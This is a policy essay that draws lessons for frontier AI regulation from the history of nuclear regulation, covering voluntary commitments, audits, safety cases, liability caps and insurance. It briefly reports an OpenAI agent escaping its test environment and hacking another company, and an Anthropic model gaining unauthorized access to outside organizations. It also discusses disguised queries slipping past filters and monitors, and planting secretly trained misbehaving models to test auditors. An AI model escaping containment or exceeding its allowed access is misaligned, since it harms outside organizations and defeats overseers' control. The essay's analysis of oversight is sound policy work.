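Companies can also remove safety requirements from their own policies. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. Critics cite this decision in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Although the new policy removed these commitments, it added regular public reports on risk.

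SB 53 had come into force less than two months earlier. The law gives companies a reason to promise less, because it makes their published safety promises enforceable. There is no evidence that this influenced Anthropic, but the incentive works against the ratchet by which voluntary good practice becomes the legal minimum.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. OpenAI tightened its own standards that year and delayed models as a result.

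In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord had no deadlines at first. In December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by the end of the month, and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies can abandon these promises more easily than a legal duty, as Anthropic's earlier decision shows.

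### Incidents, inquiries and a lawsuit

AI has not had a disaster on the scale of Three Mile Island, but it has had smaller versions of some of the events that led to stricter reactor rules. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The EU's AI Office found both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked them for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

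The AI Office was enforcing existing duties, whereas the NRC wrote hundreds of new requirements after Three Mile Island. New AI requirements could still follow. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. If the exemption applies, legislators may want to narrow it. That would add a requirement, but one based on a real incident that the original rules did not cover.

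In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity.

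As at Calvert Cliffs, the objectors are using a general law not written for this industry. But the objectors there asked a court to make a federal agency follow a specific procedure, while Public Citizen wants a court to stop private companies' work. Judges are probably less willing to do that, because they would have to decide for themselves how dangerous the models are. Even a partial win could have a large effect, since an order against five leading developers would cover most frontier work in the United States.

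### How much a few years can show

Since 2021, governments have adopted five sets of binding requirements: Biden's order, the AI Act, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. They have loosened requirements twice, by revoking Biden's order and postponing part of the AI Act. If each change were independent and equally likely to tighten or loosen the rules, the chance of at least five tightenings in seven changes would be (21 + 7 + 1) / 128, or about 23 percent. The count is weak evidence of a ratchet, especially since governments began with almost no AI rules to loosen.

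Governments withdrew or delayed AI rules unusually quickly by nuclear standards. President Trump revoked Biden's order within 15 months, and the EU postponed its high-risk requirements before they took effect. American reactor guidance kept growing for most of the 1970s. AI rules have so far tightened and loosened with elections and economic worries, which the ratchet theory does not predict.

Pressure for stricter rules has grown since April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. Bullock describes a remarkable shift in policy debate after the announcement, especially among Trump administration officials who had dismissed such risks. But this period spans only eight months, and the pressure followed new evidence of a real hazard.

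The rules are also too new for anyone to know whether they will outlast their usefulness. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied for 16 months and SB 53 for 11, while the New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027.

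## Rule designs that limit cost growth and keep risk reduction

Most binding AI rules are new or have not taken effect, so legislators can still decide how easily the rules can expand and how to remove the ones that fail. The history of nuclear regulation offers some guidance, though it shows more clearly which arrangements made safety expensive than which would have kept costs low.

### Who has to comply

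Fixed compliance costs burden small companies most, so many proposals vary the duties by developer size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes this approach in the original FRONTIER Act. The risk is that customers switch to lightly regulated substitutes, as electricity buyers switched to gas.

The EU uses computing power instead. The AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025). That threshold measures effort rather than danger, so if better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a developer could match today's threshold model in three years with an eighth of the operations and escape the rule. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be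 Internationalised in AI Governance?* treats compute thresholds as an example of misspecification, in which a rule's wording stops matching its purpose. A law could reduce the problem by using computing power only to decide which models need a quick outside test, and reserving the expensive duties for models found to have dangerous abilities.

Some critics would not regulate models at all. The Spectator Australia points out that the United States has no general electricity code but has separate rules for houses and toasters. The article contrasts this favourably with nuclear energy, where a single commission controlled the whole technology. The argument works well for software that sorts job applications but less well for hacking. The OpenAI agent that broke into another company in 2026 was taking a test at the time, and no industry's regulator was responsible for it. A few abilities are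 dangerous in any industry, and rules on models could be limited to those.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls for one federal law to replace the states' rules, arguing that a patchwork is costly and confusing. But American reactors had a single federal safety regulator and still became far more expensive, so uniform rules are not enough to prevent cost growth. States could achieve much of the saving from a single law by accepting the same safety report and audit, while keeping the power to add a duty that federal law lacks.

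### Disclosure, audits and approval

AEI would start with disclosure, which costs little and delays nobody but cannot stop a dangerous release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments may soon go much further and require risk assessments and approval before a developer starts a large training run.

A second approval before release would expose developers to the same mid-project changes as the old two-permit system for reactors. An AI version of the combined licence could avoid this by having the regulator publish the tests before training begins and allow the sale of any model that passes them. It should fix the tests but let developers choose their methods, so that they don't need as many licence amendments as Vogtle did.

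A finished model may have an ability that none of the listed tests covers. The regulator would need the power to hold back such a model, but the rules could require it to present specific evidence of danger first, so that it could not reopen every question at the end.

Audits fall between disclosure and approval. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the June draft of the Great American AI Act called for audits twice a year, compared with once a year in Illinois. Neither schedule is tied to model releases, so a company that releases a model every four months could have two models a year that no auditor examined before release. It would make more sense to require an audit only when a model's abilities increase substantially.

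Who chooses the auditor matters at least as much as the schedule. Developers hire their own auditors under the White House accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient with the client. A regulator could instead assign auditors from an approved list and bill the developer. Some researchers in Hatz's review would have private firms audit management and security and a public body test the models for the most serious dangers. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, supports putting independent monitors inside the companies.

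AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* makes a more optimistic case for voluntary effort, citing INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection body, as evidence that a safety culture can come before regulation. INPO doesn't support this claim well, because the NRC already had the power to close INPO members' plants.

### Methods, outcomes and safety cases

A regulation can set a specific rule, such as running a particular test, or a broad principle, such as keeping a certain risk low. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles, under close supervision, and adding specific rules as knowledge improves.

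This advice rests on stated assumptions, several of which are open to question. One is that regulators, despite their limited expertise, can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Another is that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. American utilities coped badly with such uncertainty, but they had already started building their plants. An AI developer can change its procedures more cheaply, so the assumption is more plausible for AI.

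The nuclear experience with principles is less encouraging than the paper's advice might suggest. The ALARA principle for radiation doses grew stricter in practice because people ignored the price of each reduction. An AI principle would need something like a price, or at least published examples of safety measures the regulator had judged unnecessary.

The best-developed way to regulate by outcome is the *safety case*, a developer's structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety policies.

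Suppose a developer claims that its model will not help an amateur make a dangerous virus. In its safety case, the developer might argue that the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge, that filters block most of the relevant questions, and that staff monitoring accounts would notice the rest. Each part needs its own evidence. If each safeguard failed 10 percent of the time and the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a thousand attempts. But a single cleverly disguised question might get past both the filters and the monitors, much as the fire at Browns Ferry disabled several safety systems at once. A good safety case has to address that possibility, which a checklist might omit.

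Feakins and colleagues think most AI safety cases so far fall short. Developers and researchers tend to write them at the end of development, arguing that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but they rely mainly on careful decisions throughout the design. A safety case should therefore begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. Otherwise it can become "paper safety", a document that approves what a company has already decided to do. Feakins and colleagues find a similar worry in the work of AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

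Safety cases let a developer choose a cheaper method that works equally well, which a prescriptive rule forbids, but this holds down costs only if the developer is willing to defend the choice. Britain has used safety cases for six decades, and Fingleton still found companies adding equipment to avoid arguments with the regulator.

### A back-fit test for AI

Late changes were among the most expensive in nuclear construction, so a new AI requirement should normally apply only to models whose training starts after its effective date. To extend it to models already trained or released, the regulator could have to pass a test like the NRC's back-fit rule and show that the benefit justifies the cost. The break-even point is:

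smallest worthwhile cut in yearly probability = yearly cost ÷ loss from the accident

If a requirement costs developers $40 million a year and the feared accident would cost $100 billion, the rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the accident by at least 0.04 percentage points, for example from 0.10 percent to 0.06 percent. That threshold is the yearly cost of the rule divided by the cost of the accident.

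This test would distinguish between cheap and expensive ways of reducing the same risk. A filter costing $2 million a year would easily pass. Retraining a $1 billion model that the developer plans to replace in a year would fail by a wide margin. The test also has to count earnings lost to delay. If the $40 million rule delayed one model by three months and the lost earnings were $400 million, the lower of the earlier estimates, the first-year cost would be $440 million and the break-even point would rise to 0.44 percentage points.

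The size of the feared loss matters even more. In the last row of the table, the loss is the death of everyone on Earth, valued at $10 million a person. The NRC uses roughly the same value of a life when it puts a price on radiation exposure.

| Loss from the accident | Yearly risk reduction that justifies $40 million a year | Yearly cost justified by a reduction of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 25 | $10,000 |
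| $10 billion | 1 in 250 | $100,000 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 2,500 | $1 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 25,000 | $10 million |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 250,000 | $100 million |
| $80,000 trillion | 1 in 2 billion | $800 billion |

The test is strict for a $1 billion accident, but almost any rule passes it when the possible loss is human extinction, because nobody can show that a rule does not reduce the risk by 1 in 2 billion. Broughel's *Rules for Robots*, a paper from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, warns AI regulators against this problem, known in philosophy as Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous loss comes to justify anything. Ignoring extreme losses would be no better, since a rule that really reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000 would be worth almost any price.

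The test therefore restrains a regulator only if something limits the probabilities it can claim. The regulator could be required to describe how the accident would happen and at which step the rule would prevent it. It could also keep a running total of the risk reductions it has claimed. Suppose it estimates the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident at 0.5 percent and has already credited twelve rules with reducing that chance by 0.04 percentage points each. Only 0.02 points remain, so a thirteenth rule could be worth at most $20 million a year, and a rule costing $40 million a year would fail the test.

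The same calculation should include any harm the rule might cause. A requirement might push users towards open models with fewer safeguards, or delay a model that helps companies find flaws in their software. When the feared loss is extinction, even a tiny increase in risk from such effects could cancel the rule's benefit. If the estimates are too uncertain for this calculation, the regulator can still rank proposed rules by how much risk each seems to remove per dollar, and start with the highest-ranked.

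Some dangers require action before an analysis can be finished. The NRC's exception for adequate protection is too vague to copy, but an AI regulator could have a narrower emergency power to suspend a model for, say, 30 days. The regulator could renew the suspension only if it published its evidence.

### Fees and deadlines

A levy on revenue would avoid the main drawback of the NRC's hourly fees, which burden unfamiliar designs most. If an AI regulator needed $300 million a year and the developers it covered had $100 billion in combined revenue, each would pay 0.3 percent of its revenue. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay $1.5 million, and one with $30 billion would pay $90 million. The larger company would then provide 30 percent of the regulator's income, which could make officials reluctant to upset it. Congress could reduce this dependence by sending the levy to the Treasury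 and setting the agency's budget separately.

Deadlines matter more in AI than in nuclear power because models lose value quickly. The 2025 executive order gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor. In that time, the price of a given AI capability would fall by 98 percent at Roodman and Bye's rate and by about 54 percent at Zhu's slower rate. During a 30-day review, the longest period of early access in the June 2026 order on AI, the price would fall by 19 percent at the faster rate and 4 percent at the slower one.

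The case against deadlines is that they lead to bad approvals, and the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* opposes the NRC's shortened timelines. Some evidence comes from medicine, where Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved just before its deadlines had more safety problems later. This may be because difficult applications take longest to review, but rushed decisions are also a plausible explanation.

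The effect of a review deadline depends heavily on what happens when it expires. Automatic approval would reward a developer for submitting evidence late, while automatic refusal would let a slow agency block a model without giving a reason. It would be better to start the review period only when the developer's file is complete, and to allow one extension if the regulator publishes its reasons. The review could also run alongside the developer's own testing, so that it adds little or no delay.

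### Who may sue, and when

Objectors in the Calvert Cliffs and Shoreham disputes raised genuine problems, even though both cases are often cited as warnings against letting the public challenge a project. The Calvert Cliffs judges had good reason to want such problems dealt with early. For AI, this suggests letting anyone challenge a testing standard in court for a few months after the regulator publishes it. After that, opponents of a particular model could argue that it had failed the standard, but not that the standard was wrong.

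This would shut out people who discovered a flaw in the standard later, but they could petition the regulator to change it, and the regulator would have to answer by a fixed date. They could also sue for compensation if a model harmed them, because a claim for damages would not delay a model's release.

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Developers already face some liability without a new law. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which an American court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. A receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that skipped a cheap and effective safeguard could be negligent even if all its competitors skipped it.

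### Liability and compulsory insurance

Ordinary liability gives a company too little reason to prevent disasters because the company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the developer's expected payment is at most $50 million a year.

Congress dealt with a similar problem in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each nuclear plant site must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every American reactor share the excess, up to roughly $165 million per reactor. These payments could total about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide on any further help for victims.

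*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The developer would be liable even if it had not been careless. Nobody else would be liable, so victims would know whom to sue. The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to buy insurance.

Insurance turns an uncertain future loss into an annual premium. Trout thinks this matters because the companies that succeed in AI may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would make them pay based on an insurer's estimate of the risk. Insurers would also have their own money at stake, and with few past accidents to learn from, they would have to study how a disaster might happen and inspect the developers, as nuclear insurers inspect plants. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which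 the utilities own jointly, requires its members to belong to INPO.

The usual criticism of a cap is that it is a subsidy. The amount is easy to write down:

yearly subsidy = yearly chance of the accident × (loss − cap)

For a reactor with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a $200 billion accident, the $16 billion liability cap is worth about $1.8 million a year, or around half a percent of a large plant's revenue. For an AI developer with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, a $200 billion cap would be worth $800 million a year, and the public would bear four-fifths of the expected loss.

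Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a cap well above the company's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, gives victims more than they would otherwise get. A cap also keeps premiums affordable, and Trout doubts that raising it far above about $200 billion would make developers more careful. This argument works for a start-up but not for the largest technology companies, several of which are worth more than $1 trillion, because a $200 billion cap would protect wealth that victims could otherwise claim. The cap would have to rise with company size. Kierans and colleagues also propose that a federal body certify developers' safety practices, and they see the protection of a cap as a way to encourage developers to adopt those practices.

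Funding a similar pool for AI accidents would be difficult. Most of the $16 billion available for nuclear accidents is money that the operators of more than 90 reactors have promised to pay. If six AI developers split the same sum, each would owe about $2.7 billion. The largest could afford that, but the full $16 billion would cover only 8 percent of a $200 billion loss. Trout expects the government to cover risks that nobody can insure.

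Insurance could either slow the growth of safety costs or set it off. If a $5 million safeguard lowers a developer's premium by only $1 million, the developer can see that it isn't worth buying. ALARA lacked this kind of signal. But Trout also expects insurers to pool their funds and lobby for stricter regulation. A single insurer that every developer had to use could demand expensive precautions without fear of losing customers. Trout suggests regulating premiums or letting developers form their own mutual insurer.

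### Investigating an incident before writing new rules

Politicians have responded quickly to AI incidents, as the NRC did to Three Mile Island. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, House members announced a bill that would let the government restrict or shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill may be a good remedy, but House members proposed it before any independent body had explained the failure.

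In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but a different agency writes the rules. The investigators therefore have less reason to protect existing rules or expand their powers. An AI investigation board could work the same way and have a right to see the developer's logs. Hatz cites research that recommends deciding in advance which events developers must report, including near-misses. The near-miss at Davis-Besse, 18 months before Three Mile Island, shows how valuable such a report could be if it reached the right people.

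A dangerous model may be in use during an investigation, so regulators can issue orders in the meantime that expire on a set date. The harder objection is that some AI accidents might leave nobody able to learn from them. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) notes that the NRC updates its rules after accidents, whereas people who fear an AI takeover expect no second chance. For those risks, regulators have to act on evidence from tests and smaller failures. They should therefore investigate an incident before making permanent rules in response to it, but they should not require an investigation before every precaution.

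### Stable rules and changing knowledge

Stable rules kept nuclear costs down in the countries that had them. But regulators know much less about AI now than they will in three years, so freezing today's rules could lock in weak ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that countries which regulated dangerous technologies early gained lasting advantages, so loose rules have drawbacks too. Requirements that change every few weeks, however, would force developers to redo finished work.

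EDF's practice of adding safety improvements with each new series of reactors suggests a partial solution. An AI regulator could likewise publish a new edition of its standards once a year, binding only on models whose training begins after publication. Developers would know when the rules would change, but not what the changes would be.

If a new requirement would prevent $40 million of expected damage a year, waiting an average of six months for the next edition costs $20 million, which is probably less than the cost of disrupting every project under way. But if the feared loss is $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, with the same probability, the wait costs $2 billion, and the regulator should use the back-fit test or its emergency power to act at once.

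Yearly editions would also give the regulator a regular chance to remove requirements. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from the Industrial Revolution, recommends adaptive rules and regulators with technical expertise. One way to make a rule adaptive is to give it an expiry date. Under the draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the federal override of state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

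An expiry date could let a useful safeguard lapse because a legislature was deadlocked or companies lobbied for inaction. The danger is smaller if only detailed requirements expire, such as a particular test or computing threshold, while the basic duties to assess risks and report incidents stay in force. A regulator that wanted to keep a test would have to show what the test had found. When disasters are rare, a lack of accidents is weak evidence for or against a test, so the regulator would have to point to faults the test had caught in real or deliberately altered models.

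### Warning signs

Governments could tell a harmful regulatory ratchet from rules that are too weak by recording the same few things every year. They would need to start soon, because if they first measure after several laws are in force, they won't be able to tell what those laws changed.

| Yearly measure | Sign of a harmful ratchet | Sign that rules are too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost per model, at a similar level of capability | Rises for several years while reviews find no more faults | Stays near zero although developers' existing practices were poor |
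| Requirements added and removed | Many added and almost none removed, with few published risk estimates | Requirements removed without evidence that the risk has fallen |
| Changes imposed on models already trained | Become routine, without an emergency | None, even after serious incidents |
| Delay beyond the developer's own tests | Grows even for models similar to earlier ones | None, because reviewers never ask for changes |
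| Serious incidents | No fewer, despite much higher spending | Outsiders discover most of them before developers report them |
| Developers near the coverage threshold | Many stay just below it to avoid the rules | Dangerous models come from companies that the rules do not cover |
| Faults planted to test auditors | Auditors find no more of them as audits get longer | Auditors miss a large share |

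Several of these measures are ambiguous on their own. If reviewers never block a model, the developers may be careful or the reviewers may be lenient. Rising costs may be justified if models are becoming more dangerous, which is why the table compares models with similar capabilities. The government should also specify how companies calculate their costs, so that companies leave out work they would have done anyway.

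Planting faults is the most direct way to check whether audits reduce risk. A regulator could give auditors a model that engineers had secretly trained to misbehave in certain situations, or a safety case with a known error, and count how often the auditors found the problem. The results would be imprecise because there would be few auditors and few models. If auditors missed 5 of 20 faults, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 49 percent, so the regulator would need several years of results to tell whether auditing was improving.
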